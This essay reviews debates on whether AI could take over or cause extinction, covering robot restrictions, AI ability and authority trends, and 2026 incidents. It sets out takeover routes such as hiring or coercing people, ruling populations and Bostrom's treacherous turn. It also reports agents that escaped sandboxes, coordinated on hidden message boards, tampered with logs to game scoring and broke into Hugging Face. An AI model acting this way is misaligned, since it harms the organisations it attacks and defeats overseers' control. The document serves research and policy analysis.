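This currently protects people against extinction, and it depends on permission because factories have to build the robots and customers have to buy them. People can also choose how the robots are designed. Vermeer and colleagues recommend building robots for one job and giving each only the strength, speed and sensors that the job requires, because a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They suggest that robots might accept updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station, and that governments might forbid human-level AI in the software that controls robots.

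The researchers expect restricting robots to be difficult. The abilities that would make a robot dangerous in an attacker's hands also make it valuable to its owner, so almost every restriction has an economic cost. A firm could also follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors could not check every machine. The researchers therefore want governments to set up the necessary institutions now, before designs and habits become hard to change.

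They also point out that robots could make it harder for people to recover from an attack. If robots have taken over repair work, there may be too few trained people to restore the water or electricity when the robots fail or turn against their owners. Buying the robots would then give an AI the physical means it lacked and make society more dependent on it.

### Paying or deceiving people instead

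An AI might not have to wait for capable robots, because it could get people to do physical work for it. The Existential Risk Observatory criticises RAND for assuming that an AI would need such robots in the disease scenario, when it might hire or persuade people instead. It could get the money by breaking into banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. RAND did allow for human help as an alternative to robots, so the disagreement is about how much that help would achieve.

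In the early stages, an AI might get much of the help it needs by hiring people. An electrician who wires a building for a company he has never heard of doesn't normally ask what the company believes. Karnofsky adds that an AI could threaten people, or sincerely promise to treat them well once it was in charge. No legislature would have to approve any of this. The AI would need only a few people, and most of them might not know who they were working for.

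An AI that relies on hired people faces two limits. Large projects need many workers, and each additional worker increases the risk that someone might notice something odd or talk to the police. More importantly, the AI could hire people to prepare for human extinction, but nobody would be left to maintain its machines afterwards. Money would stop motivating workers even earlier, because a repair crew has little use for it when the shops are empty and their families are dying. An AI could therefore use hired people instead of robots to gain power, but it would still need robots to survive without people.

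### Rule over living people

An AI that wanted to rule people would not have this problem, because its subjects could do the maintenance. They would have their own reasons to keep the power stations running, since their homes and hospitals would use the same electricity. RAND's third requirement therefore doesn't apply to such an AI.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that taking control requires far less killing than extinction does. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million people. The Observatory concludes that an AI might only have to show its strength and weaken people's ability to resist.

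The comparison leaves out the German army, which was already fighting inside the country and stayed to occupy it. Bombing alone would not have let Germany collect taxes, guard railways or arrest members of the resistance. An AI with a terrible weapon but no soldiers could make threats, as Colossus does in Jones's novel, but it would have to find out whether people were obeying, because they might agree to its demands while looking for a way to cut off its power.

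An AI might get what it needs for lasting rule from a government that had already automated surveillance and policing. Otherwise, it would depend on human officials and guards, who could change sides. Maintenance workers would have especially strong leverage because they could damage the machines, though doing so would cause blackouts for everyone else. An AI would therefore need fewer robots to rule humanity permanently than to destroy it, but more institutions, and it could use many that already exist.

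An AI could also enslave humanity first and destroy it later. The Observatory argues that once an AI is securely in control, it can bring about extinction by any method and take as long as it likes. It could order people to build the robots that would replace them. People would be supplying the physical means under compulsion, which isn't permission in any useful sense. The AI would have to stay in control for as long as it still needed them.

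### How the requirements combine

In their failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki break a catastrophe into stages. A dangerous process involving AI begins to affect the real world, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, it becomes a catastrophe for civilisation, and attempts to survive or recover fail. They insist that each stage needs its own argument, so evidence that AI could start a disaster doesn't show that nobody could stop it. For an AI acting on its own, they consider its ability, freedom to act, access, persistence and planning, and how weak the safeguards are. They don't require all of these for every kind of disaster, since a person can do great harm by misusing an AI that has little freedom of its own.

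Breaking a disaster into stages can make it seem less likely than it is. Suppose each of RAND's four requirements has an even chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of all four is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6 per cent. But a very capable AI would probably be better at gaining control of machines, at deceiving people and at arranging its own maintenance, so the requirements are not independent. Suppose instead that there is an even chance of an AI so capable that it has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, and that a less capable one would have only a 10 per cent chance of meeting each. Every requirement still has a 50 per cent chance overall, yet the chance of all four is now about 33 per cent.

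Withholding one permission can still make a large difference. Suppose almost no general-purpose robots exist, so even the very capable AI has only a 5 per cent chance of surviving without people. If the other invented figures stay the same, the chance of extinction falls from about 33 per cent to about 2 per cent. The chance that an AI could rule living people does not fall, because ruling them doesn't require surviving without them. That chance stays between 36 and 37 per cent if the other three requirements are as likely to be met for rule as for extinction, with the aim of control replacing the aim of extinction.

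## How fast AI systems are gaining ability and authority

An AI's chance of taking over depends on its ability (what it can do) and its authority (what people have let it do), and both are changing. The gradualist argument requires authority to grow slowly enough for people to learn from each step, while the argument for a fast takeoff requires ability to grow faster than people can adjust. Researchers test ability every few months, but authority has no standard measure, so the evidence about it comes from business surveys, records of how people use AI products, and the law.

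### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR introduced the best-known measure of AI ability, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave AI models the same kinds of task. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter.

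Suppose a model has even odds of finishing a task that takes a person eight hours, and its odds halve each time the task gets twice as long. It would finish 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. Its 50 per cent horizon would be eight hours and its 80 per cent horizon two hours. Both horizons measure how long the task takes a person, while the AI itself might take twenty minutes.

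AI models can complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of this time horizon: about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A few months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that would take roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

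METR's first paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the pace might have increased to a doubling every four months in 2024. The slower pace multiplies the horizon by a little over three each year, and the faster pace multiplies it by eight. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, later models would reach a working month of 160 hours in about 23 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster one.

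### What the horizon leaves out

The newest estimates are the least certain. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and left METR with little evidence of the limit of its ability. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR (2026) had already revised its set of tasks in January and made new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

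*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further METR update published in November 2026, includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, but this is much harder when success takes years to confirm or people disagree about what counts as success.

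Critics had complained about this bias for some time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences between the test tasks and real work that METR acknowledges. A computer scores every task, no task involves other AI agents, and very few punish a mistake. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low standard and that the tasks cover only software.

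Witkin goes too far if the worry is that an AI might take permissions nobody gave it. Breaking into a computer is a software task with a clear test of success, whereas governing a hostile population is not. METR's figures are therefore much more relevant to an AI's ability to steal access than to its ability to use that access to rule.

Marcus's point about reliability supports the gradualist more. Suppose a takeover plan has ten steps, a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing each, and any failure ruins the plan. It would work about once in a thousand attempts. With a 95 per cent chance at each step, it would work about 60 per cent of the time. An AI that could repair its own mistakes would do better. An AI could also run a thousand copies of itself, but with a 50 per cent chance at each step nearly all would fail, and people would probably notice some of the failures.

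### AI systems doing AI research

Software companies can use AI to improve AI long before it is reliable enough for a takeover. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent at monitoring training runs to 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

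*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about the same figures, reports that OpenAI's specialists credited humans with most of the key ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models. Some who work on the first stage of training had developed solutions with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another believed he was still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

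Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks figures like OpenAI's undermine forecasts that extend METR's trend. METR's tests suggest that leading models should finish most tasks of a few hours, but OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours. Naam adds that the length of real task OpenAI's agents could finish 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. His comparison is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it doesn't show that progress has stalled, since success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rate understates the progress.

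A test with a fixed goal gave weaker results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already worked on the problem for about two years and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, so few easy gains remained. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that the volunteers' labour was worth about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of improvement. Each AI could spend up to $10,000. Two older models made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 per cent. AI gave better value than people only on budgets up to $3,300 at most. More recent models might do better.

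### An outside look at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their main result, that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

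METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training hardware had not caused it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and notes that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. He also reports that METR's estimates of the increase in pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the tests, and that its main estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other companies.

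Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic also found that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If staff really were 12 times as productive while progress only doubled, something other than their work must be holding progress back. But they may be misjudging how long the work would have taken without AI. The first explanation fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that automating one part of research will shift the delay to another. METR found no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next twelve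 months, but it changed its mind about them several times as it learned more.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR does not accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

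### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Progress can speed up without becoming self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI could keep speeding up its own progress without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training hardware. As in Forethought's model, this happens only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down.

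Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop between AI ability and AI research would sustain itself if each extra point of ability on the Epoch index made research at least 15 per cent more productive. The gains AI engineers report suggest that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise in ability would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly fourfold increase needed to sustain the loop.

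This estimate, from September 2026, doesn't contradict METR's finding two months later. Anthropic kept adding hardware during its fast year, so the doubling doesn't show what AI would have achieved without the extra hardware. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and think the effect of each point has been growing. If that effect passed 15 per cent, there might be no obvious sign at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a self-amplifying loop can begin before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can also happen without such a loop.

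Informed people can disagree about whether AI models have crossed a company's warning threshold, which makes it harder for everyone else to know when to respond. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

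Forecasts vary widely. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extended Anthropic's internal trend and, in figures that thezvi quotes, projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In forecasts made a year earlier, the *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected the wider transformation to take decades. These forecasts are about different events. An AI that does nearly all of one company's research would still be far from running an economy because, as Cunningham and colleagues stress, AI could get better at improving AI without getting equally better at other useful work.

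### How much firms let AI do

AI's abilities are growing faster than its use in the economy. On the US Census Bureau's question, the share of firms using AI rose by about a fifth in eight months, from 18 to 22 per cent, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026. METR's horizon would more than double in eight months, even at its older, slower pace. If adoption continued to rise by half a percentage point a month, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years.

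Larger companies are adopting AI agents faster. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year before. The share of companies that saw any effect on their earnings from AI stayed at 37 per cent. Spending on AI has risen much more steeply. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026.

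None of these figures measures authority directly. A law firm counts as a user whether it has AI tidy its emails or lets AI send clients advice that no one at the firm has read. Revenue may rise because existing customers run more programs, even if they give AI no new permissions. A better measure is how often people let an agent act without approving each step.

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much freedom users give Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every action and started watching for trouble, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Whether this is safe depends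 on the damage a program could do before someone stepped in, since a payment to a stranger may be harder to undo than a bad edit to a file.

Even engineers at an AI company were recently cautious about fully delegating their work to AI. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes an August 2025 survey in which 132 of the company's engineers said they could fully delegate at most 20 per cent of their work, mainly the tedious parts. Many also worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code themselves. This worry fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because people who lose those skills find it harder to take the work back.

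### Governments, armies and infrastructure

Governments can adopt AI quickly for office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service that offered Google's Gemini model to about three million military and civilian staff. Using the model to summarise a report doesn't give it command authority, but if staff come to rely on its summaries, an error or a deception could affect decisions that people officially make. Little public data is available on more sensitive uses.

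The main international commitment on AI and nuclear weapons is political. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government created an inspection system to enforce this. The commitment also covers only the decision itself. The president could keep full authority over that decision but have ten minutes to make it because an AI analysing radar data had reported an attack that wasn't happening. RAND's researchers considered this kind of scenario.

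Rules for other weapons are looser. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and officials can decide that an appropriate level is quite low. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but progress has been slow. Asaro observed in 2006 that armies were deliberately keeping people in charge of targets, but a government could change that policy without breaking any treaty on autonomous weapons.

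Power, water and factory equipment usually changes more slowly, for the practical reasons Brooks gives, and a better AI model doesn't make old equipment easier to replace.

### Laws that keep people in charge

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest general duty of human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. High-risk uses include hiring, policing and the safety of electricity and water supplies. The Act also warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, which can make overseers less likely to step in.

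These duties were originally due to begin for most listed uses in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved that date to 2 December 2027 and gave AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028. The postponement supports the gradualist's view that institutions move slowly, but in this case it delayed a safeguard. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research and testing before a product goes on the market. It therefore barely covers an agent that helps a company train its next model.

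Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property and sign contracts. An AI in Utah cannot rent a warehouse in its own name, but a human ally could rent it, as in Karnofsky's scenarios, or a company could sign the lease on the AI's advice. Despite its law, Utah has allowed an AI to renew prescriptions, which is part of a doctor's job. Personhood laws would prevent a takeover only if the AI needed to act openly in its own name.

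### Why laboratories can move faster than everyone else

An AI company can give its own agents access without asking a regulator or persuading a customer, because it owns the code, controls the accounts and employs the people who benefit. An OpenAI researcher who wants an agent to start an experiment faces few of the obstacles that slow hospitals down.

OpenAI's figures show how quickly such permission can grow. By mid-October, more than two thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. Each day, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, up from half of one. A researcher who checked this work for eight hours a day would have about 84 minutes for every eight hours of it. Researchers have other things to do, so much of the work must go without close inspection unless other AI systems inspect it.

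OpenAI is also becoming dependent on its agents. It asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. The trade was hypothetical, and the researchers may have exaggerated. Still, a manager who wanted to switch off the agents for a safety check would apparently face objections as strong as if the check removed 40 per cent of the team.

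Much of this happens out of public view. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, including three that finished training between July and October 2026. An outsider judging only by released products might have concluded that progress was roughly on trend. METR saw more because Anthropic invited it in. OpenAI has called for laws requiring laboratories to track and report signs of self-improvement, which would make what outsiders know depend less on a company's goodwill. The Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves.

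Even if a hospital takes three years to approve an AI, later updates may replace the system it tested with a much more capable one.

### What the numbers support

The gradualist's claim that people grant power slowly and visibly is well supported for the economy as a whole. Most American firms had not reported using AI by mid-2026, and large companies were still struggling to profit from it. But the claim is false inside the AI laboratories, where agents gained a great deal of access within a year and most of the public could not see it happening. Weaker systems have come first so far, as the gradualist also claims, and their failures at judgement and long tasks are easy to see. However, people outside the laboratories learn about the strongest systems late, so they have less time to learn from them than this order suggests.

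One premise of the fast-takeoff view, that AI can speed up AI research, has gained support. METR's finding of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic is hard to dismiss, although it covers one company, depends on tests with clear answers and could be quite inaccurate. Another premise, that the process will sustain itself without ever more chips and people, remains undecided. The best available calculation put the process below the threshold for sustaining itself in September 2026. Even if it did sustain itself, that would not show that AI could persuade officials or run a power grid. METR's new tests suggest that such abilities may lag behind coding because they depend on judgement.

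Kulveit and colleagues can point to early signs of dependence. People are using agents more and requiring approval for fewer steps, and some staff would rather lose colleagues than AI. But nearly all of this evidence comes from software, where people can still go back to older tools. The adoption figures do not show that any society has lost the ability to reverse its choices.

No existing measurement shows whether a capable AI could take power that nobody had granted it, which is the question that most sharply divides gradualists from people who expect a fast takeoff. Time horizons measure what a model can do when given a task and tools, and adoption surveys count the tools people have chosen to give. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories would be reassuring if a takeover needed them at the start. If a takeover began with stolen access inside an AI company, the relevant defences would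 be the company's own, and its staff have been giving their agents more access for months because it speeds up the work.

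## Whether early incidents would bring a response in time

Brooks expects people to adjust AI systems as problems appear. This can prevent a takeover only if somebody notices an early failure, understands its cause and fixes it before a more dangerous system arrives. AI safety writers call an incident a "warning shot" if it is bad enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. In 2026 AI agents broke into several organisations without anyone telling them to, and the reaction is the best test so far of whether people adjust as Brooks expects.

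### Why a dangerous AI might give no warning

Gradualists have good reasons to expect warnings. An AI that isn't clever enough to take over may not be clever enough to realize it can't, so it might try too early and get caught. It would probably have less access than later systems and so do less damage. A real incident can also persuade people who were unmoved by arguments. A legislator who has ignored years of arguments about AI may pay attention when one breaks into a hospital's computers in her district.

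Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a hostile AI might give no warning. While it was weak, it would do best to cooperate, because people would retrain or switch off a system that rebelled. As it became smarter, it would also get better at seeming friendly. It would turn on people only when it was strong enough to win, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. Testing the AI in a closed environment wouldn't solve this, because a smart AI would behave well there in order to get out.

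He also described how gradual experience could mislead people. In his story, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on bystanders. Investigators blame poor judgement by the AI in control. People do what Brooks recommends, but because more capable systems make fewer such mistakes, they conclude that cleverer AI is safer. They therefore trust AI most when they build the first one clever enough to deceive them.

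The argument applies to protective control as well as self-preservation, since an AI whose goal was to rule people for their own good would also do better to wait. Small cases of protective control might not look like warnings. If an agent froze a bank account without permission and stopped a real fraud, the bank might approve and authorize it to freeze accounts in future.

### Would every copy hide successfully?

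One reply to Bostrom is that companies run many copies of imperfect systems, and the copies are unlikely to all hide their intentions successfully. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model that is waiting for an opportunity to act, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of revealing its intentions. If the copies make mistakes independently, the chance that at least one is exposed is more than 99.99 per cent.

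But somebody also has to notice these mistakes. If staff catch only one in a hundred, the chance that they catch any falls to about 10 per cent. Copies of the same model share most of their habits, so they may not make mistakes independently. If a developer retrains a model whenever it catches the model cheating, the training might remove the tendency to cheat, or it might remove only the kinds of cheating that the developer can see.

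The treacherous turn also requires patience. Carlsmith's conditions imply that an AI that cares only about finishing this afternoon's task gains nothing by waiting, so its misbehaviour should show early. Warnings from impatient systems are therefore likely, but people may not learn much about a patient system by fixing them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and let them install software packages through an internal service. It had not given them internet access or a way to communicate with one another. To measure their full ability, it had left off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products.

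The agents still got out and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), took control of parts of the company's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for its internal messaging platform. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

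*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes shared an unauthorised message board, and METR reported that about 700 of them joined an attempt to tamper with logs to mislead the program that scored their work.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most agents had already found the answers they needed by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. Some recognised that the attack might be unauthorised. One agent reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized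 real infrastructure harm" and paused, but another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop them. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Security staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. The agents had regained internet access and started a new message board by 8 July, the day OpenAI reported the rebuild complete.

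Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its agents had used and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

The table measures time from the day an agent first reached the internet, and includes AI companies' later commitments under an accord with the White House.

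| Event | Date | Days since first internet access |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet | 26 May 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI opens a security incident after the outage | 5 July | 40 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 46 |
| OpenAI's alarm starts its investigation | 19 July | 54 |
| OpenAI tells the public | 21 July | 56 |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | 29 September | 126 |
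| Deadline for companies to hire outside auditors | 31 December | 219 |
| Deadline for minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | 250 |

OpenAI quickly disclosed the attack once it understood what had happened. The main delay came earlier, when the evidence was already in its records but the people who could have acted on it did not know what it meant. The reply that some copies will give themselves away was correct here, since the agents left an enormous amount of evidence, but the evidence didn't prevent the attack.

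### Other unauthorised access

In September, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported another break-in. An OpenAI agent had got past the controls on a statistics website for Australia's public health insurance scheme and reached non-public files, though investigators found no patient records. The breach was minor by the standards of human hackers, but an AI company's agent had entered a foreign government's system without permission.

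By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This doesn't imply 100 attacks like the one on Hugging Face, since OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as serious and that some of the activity under review involved only ordinary public services. But many of these cases were found only through a large review after July, so people cannot assume that AI systems' failures will be noticed without a search.

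Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July, the Anadolu Agency reported, the company disclosed that its models Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. The tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest breach about three months after it happened. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later halted its external security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 9 September, Reuters was reporting a fourth incident.

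### Pauses and a cancelled release

After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that its largest planned runs stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. The company restarted the largest run on 28 August, less than six weeks after it had linked its agents to the attack. It had deactivated the internal model mainly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. In an August post, OpenAI said its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

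OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training of its most capable models for 11 days, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

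OpenAI said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is encouraging, but more capable agents might find one that is harder to exploit. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards in its working systems, but they had not verified the repairs.

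On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was also shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predict, because the company found a fault in testing and withheld the system from the public. But a model can already do harm during testing, as the July agents did, so withholding it prevents only the harm it would have done after release.

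Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on how fast to advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. A company can admit evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but it may fall behind if it is the only one to slow down. METR's study two months later found that Anthropic's progress over the preceding year had been nearly twice as fast as before, so the pace can keep rising even when companies sincerely want to slow down.

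### Who investigates

A warning is more useful if someone independent establishes its cause. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the warning signs in May and June and the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

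METR has since called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent deceived people, whether copies of it worked together, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants them to find out whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

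A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* wants AI companies to give outsiders the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wants legislation to force any that refuse. The comparison is useful because an airline cannot choose which week of a crash's history the board may study. But crash investigators usually have time to finish before airlines introduce a new kind of aircraft, whereas AI companies, unless someone makes them wait, can release a new model before investigators have understood the last one.

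### What governments did

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. They specifically agreed to watch for models gaining access to technical systems in unintended ways.

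The accord has no legal force. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* says that it creates no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise the companies, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not specify what an auditor must test. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump described the approach as "self-policing", and the administration announced a Super Intelligence Force in October to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

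CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have board committees review their compliance by then. The January date is nearly seven months after the break-in. That is quick for a voluntary agreement between rivals and a government, but in that time the length of task that AI can finish would roughly double at the slower rate METR has measured and triple at the faster one.

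State laws are binding but narrow. California's, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if someone dies or is physically injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in like July's might not count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Both laws mainly help officials learn what happened, and neither requires a company to stop training while officials find out why.

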